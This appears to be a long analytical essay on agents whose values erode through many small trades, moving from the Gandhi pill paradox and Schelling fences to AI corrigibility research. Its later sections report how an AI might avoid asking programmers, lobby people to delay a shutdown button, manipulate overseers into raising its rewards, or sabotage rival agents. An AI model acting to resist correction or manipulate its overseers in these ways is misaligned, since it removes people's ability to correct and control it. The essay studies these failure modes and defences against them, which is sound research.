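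### Drifting and changes that people welcome

The naive collector *drifts*, in the terms of Ullmann-Margalit's *Opting*, an earlier version of her paper on big decisions. Someone who drifts knows that she is making choices but not that they will transform her. Someone who *opts* makes a choice that will transform her beliefs and values and that she can't undo, and she knows both that she has a real choice and that it will have these effects. Edward VIII may have opted when he gave up the throne to marry. Someone who *converts* knows that her life is about to change but feels that she has no choice.

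The naive collector drifts, in that it knows it can accept or refuse each offer but not that the series will replace its goal. Ullmann-Margalit adds that the option a person rejects when opting stays with her, and that she may judge her life by comparing it with the one she gave up. The collector has no such comparison to make, because it never turned down a life devoted to stamps, only keeping its weight at 0.99, then at 0.98, and so on.

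But people often welcome gradual changes in their values. Pettigrew describes Giang, a very serious man who would like to value seriousness slightly less and frivolity slightly more. If he spends more time with his friend Gail, his preferences will gradually match hers. Like the collector, Giang changes in small steps, but he wants to move in this direction and knows roughly where he will stop. Someone who sets out to learn to appreciate fine cooking knows less about the result. According to Ammann, the philosopher Agnes Callard thinks such a person can act rationally on a partial grasp of a value she hopes to understand better later.

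Parenthood is harder to fit into these accounts. It can change people in ways they can't imagine beforehand, and they can't easily stop halfway. If a change were legitimate only when the person could interrupt it, having a child would be suspect. Most people don't think it is, perhaps because parents know they are making a momentous choice even if they can't foresee how it will change them.

Moral growth raises doubts about giving the starting agent a veto. Anna may once have hated the idea of becoming a vegetarian. If she only learned more about what animals feel, her underlying values may not have changed. But if her values did change, a veto for her younger self would have prevented what many people would call moral progress. Changing someone's values by argument also differs from changing them by payment. Anna may have had reasons to care more about animals, whereas the buyer gives the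 collector no reason to think pens are worth having.

### Refinement and purchase

Clara arrived at her new idea of honesty by working out what a value she already held required, not by trading. London and Mohseni (2025), in *Learning the Value of Value Learning*, prove that this kind of reflection can be worth doing even when judged by the agent's present values.

In one example, an arborist and a baker find a rare orange and quarrel over how to divide it. After thinking about what they want it for, the arborist realizes he mainly wants the seeds, and the baker realizes he mainly wants the rind. They can now divide the orange in a way that suits both better than an ordinary split.

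Suppose a single agent, the stamp collector, has never asked itself whether it prefers mint or postmarked stamps. It thinks that, on reflection, it would value one kind at 14 points and the other at 6, but it doesn't yet know which. It values a packet of unspecified stamps at 10 points, because it is equally likely to get either kind. If it works out its preference before buying, it can choose the kind it prefers, so it expects 14 points instead of 10.

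More generally, let *u*₁ and *u*₂ be the scores the agent will give to two versions of an option after reflection, and let *q* be the probability of getting the first version if it chooses without distinguishing them. Writing E for the expected value,

E[max(*u*₁, *u*₂)] > E[*q**u*₁ + (1 − *q*)*u*₂] = present value of the option

The inequality holds because the better of two unequal scores is always higher than an average of them. The proof mainly assumes that the agent thinks the two scores might differ, since otherwise it has nothing to discover, and that its present score for the option equals the score it expects to give that option after reflection. If it already expected to value the option more, it should value it more now. Because reflection takes time, London and Mohseni conclude that if each further round is worth less than the last, the agent should continue as long as the expected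 benefit of another round is worth the time.

London and Mohseni distinguish changes that transform an agent's preferences from refinement, which makes its existing commitments more precise. The price of a value change also reflects this difference. A collector that expects to gain 4 points from reflection would pay up to 4 points for the chance to reflect, so the price of reflecting is negative. In Case B, every change has a positive price.

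The assumption about expected scores also fails for a collector that sells its values. A pure stamp collector gives 100 pens a score of 0. If it knows the chain will turn it into a pure pen collector, it knows it will later score those pens at 100. But it has learned nothing about pens that would lead it to raise its present score.

This difference matters more over many steps. If an agent's score always equals the score it expects to give after the next refinement, its first score equals the score it expects to give after the last refinement. Its values may still change a lot, but it can't predict in which direction. The buyer's changes all go in the same direction, and a collector that knows about them can predict where they lead.

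It can be hard to tell whether someone has refined a value or sold it. Suppose a company pays a woman to promote its pens, and she comes to love them. She may have discovered that she always liked well-made things, or the payments may have changed her taste. Refinement is more likely if she would have been glad to explore that taste without payment.

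## What an agent can do

Correct predictions protect the stamp collector, but it may not be able to know how many offers are coming. It can still adopt a policy before the first offer arrives. Each policy below makes one of the chain's premises false, and most of them work only if later versions of the collector, with different values, keep following them.

The Case B collector starts with a weight of 0.99 on stamps. Suppose a buyer offers to increase the collector's resources by 1 percent for each 0.01 reduction in that weight. By the values the collector holds at each step, no single trade is worse than losing 0.4 percent of its resources, so a naive collector accepts all 98 offers. It ends with 2.65 times its original resources and a weight of 0.01. By its original values, this outcome is as bad as losing 97 percent of the resources it started with.

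### Refusing every offer

The simplest policy is never to trade away any part of one's values. An agent that follows it rejects the third premise, that each offer includes a benefit large enough to outweigh the loss, because it counts no benefit as large enough. The collector doesn't need to forecast or calculate anything. Its weight also stays at 0.99, so it always has the same values as when it adopted the policy.

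But the collector gives up benefits that it would judge worth having. If it took nine of the buyer's offers and stopped at a weight of 0.90, it would have 9.4 percent more resources. By its starting values, 7.4 percent more would make up for the change, so it would come out ahead by the equivalent of about 1.8 percent. It would also have to refuse a buyer who offered 100 times its resources for the whole conversion, although about 90 times would be enough to compensate it.

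One reader of *Schelling fences on slippery slopes* proposed a milder rule for Gandhi: refuse any change to his utility function unless it improves him by his own values. This permits changes he would pay to have, such as the taste for revenge that deters thieves. But if Gandhi counts the million dollars as part of the change, the first pill may also pass, and the chain can begin. He therefore has to judge the change apart from any payment. That is easy when a buyer hands over money, but harder for Miller and colleagues' competing machines, which are rewarded with better treatment from others because of their new values.

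### Choosing where to stop

The fifth premise is that the changes accumulate without limit, and a fence sets a limit. Scott Alexander based his version of the fence on the Schelling point, an option that people tend to settle on without discussing it because it stands out. The term is named after the economist Thomas Schelling. In *Schelling fences on slippery slopes*, the Schelling point is a dividing line that may be arbitrary but takes on special value.

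Alexander's other example shows why the line should be conspicuous. He is playing a computer game in the evening and has work the next day. At midnight, ten more minutes of play seem worth more than ten minutes of sleep, and at 12:10 they still do, so he plays until sunrise. If he decides early in the evening to stop at midnight, he can weigh stopping then against giving up his only credible limit and probably playing all night. At 12:01 he could try to set a new limit of 12:10, but that is a less natural place to stop.

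A commenter objected that Gandhi's limit of 95 percent is not a Schelling point, since nobody else would arrive at it without being told. The commenter compared it to a speed limit, which is an arbitrary number that works because an authority imposes it.

The same is true of the collector's fence at 0.90. Stopping there is best if each offer brings 1 percent, because the ninth trade is the last one worth making by the starting agent's values. If the buyer pays only the minimum that each current agent will accept, the first nine payments add up to about 1.1 percent. To the starting agent, stopping at 0.90 would then be as bad as losing about 6 percent of its resources. This is much better than losing 99 percent, but refusing every offer would have been better still. A fence limits the agent's losses, but whether the agent gains anything depends on the payments.

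Case A has a more natural stopping point. The pure stamp collector can put a fence at 0.51 and keep the buyer's token payments without losing any stamps. But a collector at 0.51 is almost indifferent between stamps and pens, so it has little reason to defend the fence.

### Moving the fence

At a weight of 0.90, the Case B collector can gain another 1 percent by accepting a change that it considers as bad as losing about 0.05 percent. It still wants a fence somewhere, and if it could choose a new one that was sure to hold, it would put the fence at 0.69. A collector at 0.69 would also want a fence but would put it at 0.44, and one at 0.44 would put it at 0.25.

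*Schelling Shifts During AI Self-Modification* (2018) describes the same problem for an AI that improves itself by rewriting its own code. Each version thinks it can safely give up 5 percent of its remaining adherence to some constraint. Limiting the size of each modification doesn't prevent this. Forbidding the AI to modify the same parameter twice in a row doesn't either, since a later version may reconsider that parameter after any number of other changes.

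Legal rules can move in this way too. In *The Camel's Nose Is in the Tent*, Rizzo and Whitman consider a rule that exempts murderers with an IQ of 70 or below from execution. The fixed number stops judges from extending or narrowing the exemption one similar case at a time. But the number is arbitrary, which makes the rule harder to defend when someone asks why the limit should be 70 rather than 69. The rule may then move by the same small steps that the individual decisions would have taken.

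A rule may last longer if it allows rare exceptions. For example, people under 18 are legally minors but can ask a court to emancipate them in unusual circumstances. This relieves the pressure to change the age for everyone, as long as courts don't treat each exception as a reason for the next. A collector could likewise pass its fence only for an exceptional offer, but it would have to judge what is exceptional by a standard that doesn't change with its weight.

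A commenter on *Schelling Fences versus Marginal Thinking* (2019) recommends never breaking a rule, only replacing it with a better one. This is reasonable advice for someone whose values are stable, but it also allows a collector to move its fence from 0.90 to 0.69.

### Making the fence hold

Gandhi could swear an oath to take only five pills. *Schelling fences on slippery slopes* suggests that if he didn't trust himself to keep it, he could give his most valuable possessions to a friend, who would destroy them if he took a sixth pill.

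If the collector thinks only about the next trade, a deposit of 1 percent of its resources is enough. If it expects to establish a new fence at 0.69, it stands to gain the equivalent of 8.6 percent, so the deposit has to be about 8 percent, and more if the buyer raises the payments. The deposit must also be something that later collectors will value. If the Case A collector deposits 100 stamps, they are worth 100 units to it at first but only 51 when its weight has fallen to 0.51. Raw resources that can be made into either item are a better choice.

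The friend is another weak point. One commenter asked whether an enforcer could be subverted, and a buyer who can pay the collector to change its values might be able to pay the friend to do the same. Another commenter suggested that Gandhi commit himself to giving all the money to charity and then take every pill. Someone replied that a Gandhi with 1 percent of his pacifism would have no reason to keep this commitment, and others answered that a precommitment he could break wasn't much of a precommitment. That is true, but it means that something other than Gandhi's promise has to ensure that the charity gets the money.

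Resolute choice doesn't require a deposit or a friend. *Temptation and Preference-Based Instrumental Rationality* (2017) gives the example of someone who plans to stream one TV episode during her coffee break and then wants to watch another. By her own standards, she seems to do better if she resists, without paying to bind herself. Her change of preference is temporary, so she will probably be glad later that she stopped. The collector's preferences at 0.90 have changed permanently, however, so if it keeps to the fence, it will continue to wish it hadn't.

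*Rationality and the Structure of the Self, Volume II* attributes to McClennen the view that the later self has an incentive to cooperate with the earlier self's resolve when doing so is best for the two of them together. The collector at 0.90 has benefited from the plan by receiving nine payments, but it keeps them even if it now abandons the plan. A commenter compared Gandhi's situation to that of Parfit's hitchhiker, a man stranded in the desert whom a driver will rescue only if he is going to pay once they reach town. When they arrive, he no longer needs the driver. But he still has the values he had when he made the promise, whereas the collector now cares less about what its promise was meant to protect.

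The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that inconsistency over time may be inevitable for someone who has changed so much that no lasting concerns remain. A collector at 0.90 is far from that point, since it still spends nine-tenths of its resources on stamps. At 0.10, an appeal to its old love of stamps would be much weaker. This is a reason to put a fence near the beginning, where the agent still shares most of the values behind it.

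For people, keeping to a rule may also slow the change in values. *Schelling Fences versus Marginal Thinking* discusses a parent who stops work at a fixed time to collect the children. On any one evening, finishing a task may seem worth more than a little extra time with them, but the habit of family dinners takes years to build. One commenter objected that such rules protect only the behavior that a person's present values favor, so if the values change anyway, the later self is left in conflict with the rule. Defenders of the post replied that people strengthen values by acting on them. The stamp collector can't strengthen its values this way, because making stamps has no effect on its weights.

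### Expecting one breach to lead to the rest

The man at his computer stops at midnight because he expects that otherwise he will play all night. The collector can reason the same way. If it breaks the fence at 0.90 and the chain then runs to 0.01, the result is as bad, by its values at 0.90, as losing about 95 percent of its resources, even after all the payments. If it manages to stop at 0.69, the result is as good as gaining 8.6 percent. On the logarithmic scale, this means it should keep the fence if it thinks the chance of running to 0.01 is more than about 3 percent.

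Another reader of *Schelling fences on slippery slopes* took this further and argued that Gandhi should treat the entire slope as a single choice. Each successor will reason as he does, so deciding to take one step amounts to deciding to take them all. The reader compared this to the old warning that an alcoholic cannot drink "just once".

A third reader described a model in which this kind of expectation creates a fence without anyone making a promise. A group of people, ranked by how radical they are, votes repeatedly on whether to kill its most radical member. Each member wants everyone more radical than them killed, unless that would lead to their own death. A group of nine kills one person and stops at eight. If the eight killed another, the killing would continue until only four were left, so the four most radical members vote against it and the motion fails. In general, the group stops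 when its size is a power of two.

The voters' preferences stay the same, and they all know what would follow each vote. The collector at 0.90, however, has to estimate what its successors will do, and it may persuade itself that a fence at 0.69 would hold. That is harder to believe if breaking the current fence means breaking a conspicuous one, because an agent that has broken its most obvious limit has evidence that it will break less obvious ones too.

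That evidence is useful only if the agent remembers it accurately. In *Willpower and Personal Rules* (2004), the economists Roland Bénabou and Jean Tirole show that self-serving distortions of memory limit people's self-control. For example, someone who remembers last week's lapse as a special occasion will not expect a lapse this week to lead to another.

### Judging every offer by the starting values

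An agent can use an anchor, which is a fixed record of its starting values. The collector consults this record whenever someone offers to change its weights, but still uses its current weights to decide what to make. The first premise then no longer holds, because the agent doesn't judge these offers by its current utility function.

In Case A, the pure stamp collector still accepts the token payment to move to 0.51. But when the buyer offers it 4 stamps to cross the midpoint, it uses the recorded values to calculate a loss of 100 stamps, so it refuses and the chain ends.

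In Case B, suppose the buyer offers only what each current agent asks for. The anchored collector accepts the first step, from 0.99 to 0.98, because the starting agent and the current agent are the same. For the second step, the current agent asks for 0.19 percent more resources, but by the starting values the step requires about 0.61 percent more, so the collector refuses and stays at 0.98. If each offer brings 1 percent instead, the collector accepts nine and stops at 0.90, which is where the best fence would be, without having to know the offers in advance.

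The collector could instead price the whole distance from its starting weight and compare that with everything it has received so far. This also stops the chain, but only at 0.77 if the payments are 1 percent. At that point the payments add up to 24.5 percent and the price of the whole distance is 24.3 percent, so the collector has used up nearly all the gain it had at 0.90. It does better if each new payment has to cover what that step adds to the total price.

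Whichever method an agent uses, it has to measure the distance by its starting values. A collector at 0.50 that used its current weights would conclude that moving away from 0.99 had made it better off.

A later collector at 0.90 would want to remove the anchor, for the same reason that it would want to move a fence. But removing the anchor changes how the collector will handle offers. If the anchor covers this change too, the collector has to judge the removal by the starting values, and by those values it should refuse. An anchor can therefore protect against its own removal in a way that a simple limit on the weight does not.

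The protection must cover indirect methods, such as hiring a technician to erase the record. It can't cover every decision, though. If the starting values governed all the collector's decisions, its new weights wouldn't affect what it made, and a buyer who checked would have no reason to pay for them.

### What an anchor keeps out

An anchor also blocks some changes the agent would later endorse, as Anna might endorse her new concern for animals. Rizzo and Whitman discuss a related complaint about slippery slope arguments, which they call the presentism objection. The complaint is that such arguments seem to favor the current point of view over a future one and to rule out the possibility that people will have new values when the time comes to decide.

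A commenter on *Schelling Shifts During AI Self-Modification* made a similar point about AI. One of a system's values may drift because it conflicts with the others, and on reflection the original value may look like a mistake. The commenter suspected that an AI protected against all such drift would no longer be fully general.

An anchor allows some reflection. The collector that had never considered whether it preferred mint or postmarked stamps could still find out, because its starting values give it a reason to. But the anchor blocks any change whose merits the agent can't recognize from its starting values. Some of these changes would be moral progress and others would be corruption, and the agent can't use its starting values to tell which are which.

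An anchor is also harder to use when the original values are vague. Rizzo and Whitman discuss a rule that bans vehicles from a park. To decide whether it covers toy cars or wheelchairs, a court can look to the rule's purpose, which was presumably to protect pedestrians from serious accidents. This is harder with a standard like "serious literary value," which judges can interpret differently, so the rule may gradually change anyway.

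The stamp collector can record its starting weight as a number. Gandhi would have to record something like a commitment to nonviolence, and a later Gandhi would have to interpret it. After fifty pills, he might sincerely conclude that the commitment had always allowed a few exceptions.

### Wanting to keep one's values

The collector might also care about its own values directly, apart from how many stamps they lead it to make. The second premise, that the current agent loses little from a small enough change, would then be false. Suppose the collector charges an extra 1 percent of its resources for every 0.01 change in its weight. The ordinary price falls with the square of the size of the step, but the extra charge falls only in proportion to it, so the buyer can't avoid the charge by taking smaller steps.

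Going from 0.99 to 0.01 in 98 steps then takes about 2.8 times the collector's original resources, whereas a 4.7 percent increase was enough before. This is a large improvement, but the starting agent would need about 90 times its resources to make up for the loss of stamps alone.

The buyer can also start by removing the preference. If the collector cares only about its weight on stamps and chooses naively, it expects that weight to stay the same, so caring less about it would not affect anything the collector values. The collector gives up the preference for a token payment, and the buyer can then change the weight as cheaply as before.

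To prevent this, the collector would have to want to keep the preference itself as well. Say that it would charge *P* to give up the entire preference at once, and that its charge for giving up any part is proportional to how much of the preference it still has. If the buyer removes the preference in *n* equal pieces, the first costs *P*/*n*, the second slightly less, and so on. The total is

*P* × (*n* + 1) / (2*n*)

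Ten pieces cost 55 percent of *P*, and the total never falls below half of *P*, however small the pieces are. A preference that covers itself therefore helps, because the buyer can't make the total price arbitrarily small.

How much it helps depends on *P*. If *P* is worth 10 percent of the collector's resources, the buyer can remove the preference for about 5 percent and then convert the collector for another 4.7 percent. A much larger *P* protects the collector more, but also makes it refuse more changes that would have benefited it. If *P* is infinite, the collector again refuses every offer.

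The calculation also assumes that the collector minds a tiny change in exact proportion to its size. Gandhi doesn't seem to, since he regards a version of himself with 99 percent of his pacifism as nearly the same person. If an agent's dislike of a change grows with the square of the change's size, a buyer can weaken that preference in small steps, just as it weakens the collector's interest in stamps.

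## What a designer can do

An anchor stops buyers from changing the agent's goals, but it also stops the designer from correcting them. Suppose the designer meant to build a pen collector and specified stamps by mistake. The correction is a loss of 100 stamps by the collector's starting values, so an anchored collector refuses it. The designer wants an agent that accepts corrections from its developers but doesn't let anyone else buy changes to its goals. A correction and a purchase both change the utility function, so the agent can't tell them apart from the change alone.

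### Why an agent may avoid correction

An agent that knows its values are unfinished may still interfere with the process of completing them. Armstrong (2015), in *Motivated Value Selection for Artificial Agents*, imagines an agent that is supposed to learn its values from people. It is unsure whether it should value baking cakes or causing deaths, and considers the two equally likely. It can bake one cake or cause three deaths, and it can first ask its programmers which it should value. Until it learns the answer, it counts each cake and each death as half a point. It doesn't ask, because causing three deaths without asking scores 1.5 points, while asking gives it an even chance of ending up with one cake or three deaths, which averages 1 point.

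The agent makes this mistake because it judges its later choices by its present values. If it instead scores each future by the values it will have there, it asks the programmers when it can't predict their answer. But if it already expects them to say "cake," it again doesn't ask. Asking would lead to one cake, worth 1 point, while staying ignorant would still lead to three deaths, worth 1.5 points to an agent that remains undecided.

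Armstrong would rule this out by requiring that, on average, the agent expect to end up with the values it has now. London and Mohseni use much the same condition for reflection. An agent that was sure to hear "cake" would then value cake already and would gain nothing by avoiding the question. The condition must also hold given any particular fact. Otherwise the agent might avoid learning that the right option is whichever one is harder to produce. That fact favors neither cake nor death until the agent finds out which is harder. Armstrong doesn't know how to build a general agent that meets this condition, so he turns to a rougher method.

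### Paying the agent in points

The donor who switched her gift to Oxfam wanted £9 of real money in return. A designer can instead pay an agent in points, by adding a constant to its utility function. This is how Armstrong's indifference method works. When a permitted signal changes the agent's utility function from *v* to *w*, the agent adopts

*w* + E(*v* if unchanged) − E(*w* if changed)

The first term, *w*, is the new goal. The other two are fixed numbers once the change has happened, so they don't affect what the agent does afterward. E(*v* if unchanged) is the score the agent would have expected by its old goal, *v*, without the change. E(*w* if changed) is the score it expects by its new goal. Subtracting E(*w* if changed) cancels what the agent expects to get from *w*, so its expected score is the same as if nothing had changed.

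Suppose the signal turns the pure stamp collector in Case A into a pure pen collector. It would have made 100 stamps and will now make 100 pens, so its new function is pens + 100 − 100. If it could make 300 pens instead, the function would be pens + 100 − 300. It expects 100 points either way, so it has no reason to seek an easier goal or avoid a harder one.

*Proper value learning through indifference* first considers compensating the agent for exactly what it would lose as measured by *v*, which means subtracting E(*v* if changed) instead. This fails if *w* differs from *v* only by scoring every outcome 10 points lower. The loss measured by *v* is then zero, so the agent would get no compensation, end up 10 points down and therefore resist the change. If *w* scored every outcome 10 points higher, the agent would sacrifice up to 10 points to bring the change about. Subtracting E(*w* if changed)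 removes both incentives.

The agent also has to calculate what would happen if its goal stayed the same, even when a change is almost certain. Armstrong therefore sends the signal through a random process with a tiny chance, such as one in 10^100, of blocking it. The agent can work out what it would expect in that case without false beliefs.

Until the signal arrives, the agent acts as if its goal will never change. Suppose the collector can make 60 stamps today or 100 tomorrow, and the signal will turn it into a pen collector overnight. It waits, because E(*v* if unchanged) includes the 100 stamps it would have made tomorrow. In the morning it wants pens, so it never makes any stamps. Armstrong also points out that the agent will give up anything it may value in the future for a tiny gain now. He considers this undesirable but says indifference requires it.

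### Whoever controls the signal

Each permitted change leaves the agent's expected score unchanged, so a series of them does too. Whoever controls the signal can therefore change the collector's values as much as they like, in one step or a thousand, without giving it anything in return.

In Case B, an indifferent collector accepts even the last step, from 0.01 to zero, which it would otherwise refuse no matter what it was offered. The indifference method removes this protection because it scores the old future by the old function and the new future by the new one, and both scores are finite.

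One reader of *Proper value learning through indifference* objected that such an AI would not resist a saboteur or an accident either. Armstrong replied that the agent is indifferent only to changes that happen in a specified way, such as through certain types of conversation with certain people, and would resist any other change as an ordinary agent would. When the reader asked about an AI that lost the memory holding its goal and had random noise in its place, Armstrong answered that the agent would try to prevent this too, because it is not one of the permitted changes.

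This answer depends on how the designer defines a permitted change. Suppose the collector accepts any instruction signed with its developer's digital key. It will protect its goal from a technician who tries to rewrite its memory, but not from a thief who has stolen the key. Another reader worried that whoever controlled the updates might be corrupt or make a mistake, and thought that compensating the agent in its current utility might be more stable against rogue updates. A thief would then need real stamps to change the goal, but not many if he could divide the change into small enough steps.

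The agent also has no reason to protect the signal itself. Armstrong discusses an AI that is indifferent to whether someone presses its off switch. It won't disable the switch to avoid being turned off, but it may take the switch apart if it needs the materials. He concludes that designers must combine indifference with more active measures.

An agent that is indifferent to changes in its own goal may still try to change the goals of others. In *Indifference* (2019), which uses a formalism developed with Henrik Åslund, Armstrong imagines two self-driving cars training for a race. Ice sometimes forms on the training track, and when a car skids, its controllers brake it remotely and compensate it for the lost reward. They do this so the car won't learn to avoid ice, because the real race will be in the tropics. Neither car minds being braked, but each learns to force the other onto the ice,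 because the car still racing is then likely to win.

Armstrong's solution corrects both cars' rewards whenever either car's goal changes. The correction cancels whatever a car gains by forcing its rival onto the ice. The formalism also allows a different change at every time step, because designers are unlikely to get an agent's goals right in only two tries.

### A trader who can predict the change

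Someone who knows when an indifferent agent's goal will change can exploit the agent even without controlling the signal. *'Indifference' methods for managing agent rewards* (Armstrong and O'Rourke, 2017) describes an agent whose reward is fixed at a constant whenever a coin lands heads. The agent will bet on tails at any odds, because losing the bet doesn't lower its reward. An agent that is indifferent to a change in its goal will likewise bet at any odds that the change won't happen.

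In *resource gathering and precorriged agents* (2015), Armstrong describes someone who asks an agent for £1 million and promises to return three times as much tomorrow if the agent still has the same goal. Everyone, including the agent, knows the goal will change overnight. The agent hands over the money anyway, because an agent that was going to keep its goal would hand it over.

A trader can also buy things the agent doesn't want yet and sell them back later. Suppose the stamp collector will become a pen collector tomorrow. It owns a machine that can make or destroy 100 pens but is useless for stamps. The trader offers one stamp for the machine, and the collector accepts. The next day, the collector wants the machine back and will trade away resources it could otherwise have turned into almost 100 pens.

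Armstrong's repair is to make the agent care about keeping resources that it may want later. Let *P*(*v*) be the probability that its next goal will be *v*, and let −*v* be the opposite goal, which scores every outcome with the sign reversed. The agent's present utility function becomes

*u* + *C* × sum over possible goals of (*Q*(*v*) × *v*), where *Q*(*v*) = (*P*(*v*) + *P*(−*v*))/2

*u* is the agent's present goal, and the constant *C* determines how much it cares about keeping its options open. Each possible goal has the same weight as its opposite, so the two cancel in the agent's present choices. The collector doesn't yet care how many pens there are, but it acts as if it will learn tomorrow whether it wants more or fewer. The machine would be useful either way. If *C* is 1, the machine is worth 100 points, so the collector won't sell it for fewer than 100 stamps.

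The repair has a weakness, which Armstrong acknowledges. The collector also prepares for a goal that it knows it won't have. A machine that could only destroy 100 pens would be worth 50 points to it, so a trader could sell it the machine for almost 50 stamps. But if the collector gave extra weight only to making pens, it would already be partly a pen collector. Armstrong suggests that it could avoid the worst trades by refusing prices far from those that other people accept. If the goal will change several times, the designer can apply the repair to the last change first and work backward. The repair protects the agent's resources from traders, but whoever controls the signal can still change its goal for free.

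### Counting the values an agent will have later

The philosopher Simon Goldstein proposes a different way to make an AI accept correction. The AI would follow Pettigrew's rule and average the scores of its present and future selves, so it could gain by changing its goal.

In Goldstein's example, an AI gets one point per paperclip and has made 500. If it keeps its goal, it will make 500 more. People want it to make staples instead, and they offer it a new utility function that gives 10 points per staple. If it accepts, it will make 500 staples. It compares

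keep: (1,000 + 1,000)/2 = 1,000
switch: (500 + 5,000)/2 = 2,750

The AI switches because its present function gives the second future 500 points for the paperclips it has already made, and its future function gives that future 5,000 points for the staples.

Whether the AI agrees to switch depends on how many points the new utility function assigns. If each staple were worth one point, switching would yield only 500 points on average, and the AI would refuse. It accepts only if each staple is worth more than 3 points. Goldstein calls raising the scores in this way *sweetening* the new utility function. But points, unlike stamps, can be assigned without limit, so a saboteur can sweeten a function as easily as a designer can, and the AI will prefer whichever function it expects to yield the highest score.

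The AI also has a reason to raise the scores in its own utility function, since it would rather get 10 points per paperclip than one. It may work on that instead of making paperclips, and if only people can change the scores, it may manipulate them into doing so. The indifference method avoids this problem by subtracting whatever the AI expects the new goal to give it.

Goldstein's first remedy follows Pettigrew's suggestion of giving less weight to selves whose values are far from those of the current self. At 10 points per staple, the AI is indifferent to switching if its present function has 8/9 of the weight:

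8/9 × 500 + 1/9 × 5,000 = 1,000

At 100 points per staple, the present function needs 98/99. So the higher the new scores, the less weight the future self gets.

Ignoring successors whose goals differ too much can stop a single extreme offer, but whether it stops a series of small ones depends on which goals the AI measures the difference from. Suppose a collector can make 100 items and gives each stamp one point and each pen none. It averages its own score with its successor's if their scoring functions differ by at most 0.1 points for every item, and otherwise uses only its own score. If someone offers to make each pen worth 1.1 points at once, the collector ignores the 110 points its successor would get from making pens. It would lose the 100 points it gets from stamps, so it refuses.

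Now suppose the offers raise the value of a pen by 0.1 points at a time. The first ten don't change what the collector makes, so it will accept them for a token payment. Stamps and pens are then worth one point each. After the eleventh, its successor would make 100 pens and score them at 110, while the current collector scores them at 100. The average is 105, which is better than the 100 it expects from keeping its goal, so it would accept this offer even without a payment.

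The collector could instead measure distance from an anchor, its starting function. By the eleventh offer, both the collector and its successor are far from that function. If the collector ignores both their scores and uses the starting function, it compares 100 stamps with none and refuses. Ignoring only the successor's score isn't enough, because the current collector values 100 pens as much as 100 stamps and would still accept the trade for a token payment.

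Goldstein assumes that a future AI gives no weight to its past utility functions. He notes that if it did, there would always be a limit to how far people could persuade it to change. The same limit would stop the chain of trades, so an AI that people can correct without limit in this way has no protection against a long series of small offers.

His second remedy is to penalize effort. If an action takes little effort, perhaps measured by how much computation it uses, the AI counts the scores of its future selves. If it takes a lot, the AI uses only its present function. Manipulating people into raising its scores would usually take a lot of effort, so the AI would gain nothing by it, whereas accepting an offer from its designers would be easy. But accepting an outsider's offer is just as easy, so this remedy doesn't help the designers keep buyers away.

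Goldstein points out that many low-effort actions can add up to a high-effort one. He suggests that the threshold for a series of actions could be the sum of the thresholds for each. This makes the AI's judgments consistent but doesn't limit the total effort of the series. If the threshold is 10 units per action, twenty actions of 9 units each total 180, which is still below the combined threshold of 200.

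### Agents that protect their own correctability

The indifference method doesn't give an agent a reason to maintain the mechanism that lets people correct it, or to include that mechanism in other agents it builds. *Corrigibility with Utility Preservation* (Holtman, 2020) addresses this with a safety layer that designers can add to any agent that maximizes utility.

The paper's example is an agent that runs a car factory for 25 time steps. It gets 2 points for each petrol car and 1 for each electric car. If the agent doesn't interfere, people decide that the factory should stop making petrol cars, and at the end of the sixth step they press a button that changes the score for a petrol car to −2. In each step, the agent can build 10 cars, or build 9 and lobby people to press the button earlier or later. In simulations without the safety layer, the agent delays the press if it has any lobbying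 power. If it has enough, nobody presses the button while the factory is running.

Holtman shows that a designer can remove this incentive by adjusting the rewards. At one particular level of lobbying power, the agent stops lobbying if an electric car is worth exactly 2 points after the button press. At 1.5 points it still lobbies for a delay, and at 2.5 it lobbies for an earlier press. The designer would have to set this number before starting the agent, because the agent could lobby anyone who tried to set it later. Holtman credits Armstrong with the insight that the agent can calculate the right compensation itself when someone presses the button.

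Holtman proves that the safety layer works in a large set of non-hostile universes and that agents with the layer have an incentive to protect its key parts. A hostile universe may contain forces strong enough to break the layer.

The paper also strengthens the agent's incentive to preserve its utility function by adding a rule that prefers actions that leave the reward function unchanged. How much this rule would help the stamp collector depends on how strong the preference is. If it only breaks ties, the collector will refuse to lower its weight from 1 to 0.51 for nothing, but will still do so for one stamp. If it overrides everything else, the collector will refuse every offer.

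Between these extremes, the collector could charge a fixed amount for any change, however small. Suppose the Case B collector charges an extra 1 percent of its resources each time. Smaller steps lower each ordinary price but add more fixed charges. The cheapest chain from 0.99 to 0.01 has about 21 equal steps and takes 53 percent more resources. But a naive collector might sell the charging rule for a single charge, so the designer has to keep buyers from changing the rule.

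*Corrigibility Transformation* takes another approach, which rewards the agent for accepting updates to its goal. The amount is based on the agent's prediction of how much reward it would get if it could prevent the updates at no cost, so it has nothing to gain by preventing them. A modified version extends this to new agents that the first one creates, and keeps an agent from deliberately changing its own goal. In two experiments in gridworlds, which are small simulated worlds made of squares, agents learned goals transformed this way and behaved as intended. Like the indifference method, this one still requires the designer to define which updates are proper.

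### What developers write down

Developers train large language models rather than giving them an explicit utility function, and some publish documents describing how they want the models to behave. In its constitution for its Claude models, published in January 2026, Anthropic asks Claude not to undermine legitimate human oversight, including retraining and shutdown. But it also asks Claude to resist attempts to destabilize its values through role-play, hypothetical cases or persistent pressure.

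The constitution includes a short list of hard constraints, such as never helping to create weapons capable of mass casualties. Claude should keep to these even if it can't immediately answer an argument for an exception. They resemble Gandhi's absolute prohibition, since no benefit is supposed to outweigh them, and dividing a violation into small steps doesn't make it acceptable. But the constitution leaves most of what it covers to Claude's judgment, and a series of small concessions could still add up there.

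The document also covers theft. If Claude has strong evidence that someone has stolen its weights, the numbers that determine how it behaves, it should stop helping and become passive. But even then it should not deceive people, try to escape or resist retraining, so the thief could try to retrain it to cooperate. Anthropic accepts this risk because a model that resisted retraining whenever it judged the trainer illegitimate might also resist its developers.

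OpenAI's Model Spec ranks instructions by their source, and neither users nor developers who build on its models can override the rules at the top. It also says that a model should not adopt goals of its own, such as preserving itself or acquiring resources. A buyer would then have little to offer the model, since the stamp collector sells its values only because it wants stamps. People could still influence the model through its instructions or its training. Both documents describe how the models' makers want them to behave, but a model might behave differently.

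### Limits on each change and on the total

A designer could limit how much an agent's values can change at once. In Case B, a limit of 0.01 on each reduction in weight would block a single trade from 0.99 to 0.01 but allow all 98 small ones. The limit would slow the process down, which helps if somebody is watching and can step in.

A limit of 0.05 on the total distance from the starting weight would stop the collector at 0.94, however many steps it took. Even if the buyer paid nothing, the starting agent would consider the move to 0.94 only as bad as losing about 3 percent of its resources. The designer should measure the distance between the starting and proposed weights rather than add up every change along the way. Otherwise, a collector that went from 0.99 to 0.98 and back three times would exceed the limit even though its weight ended where it started.

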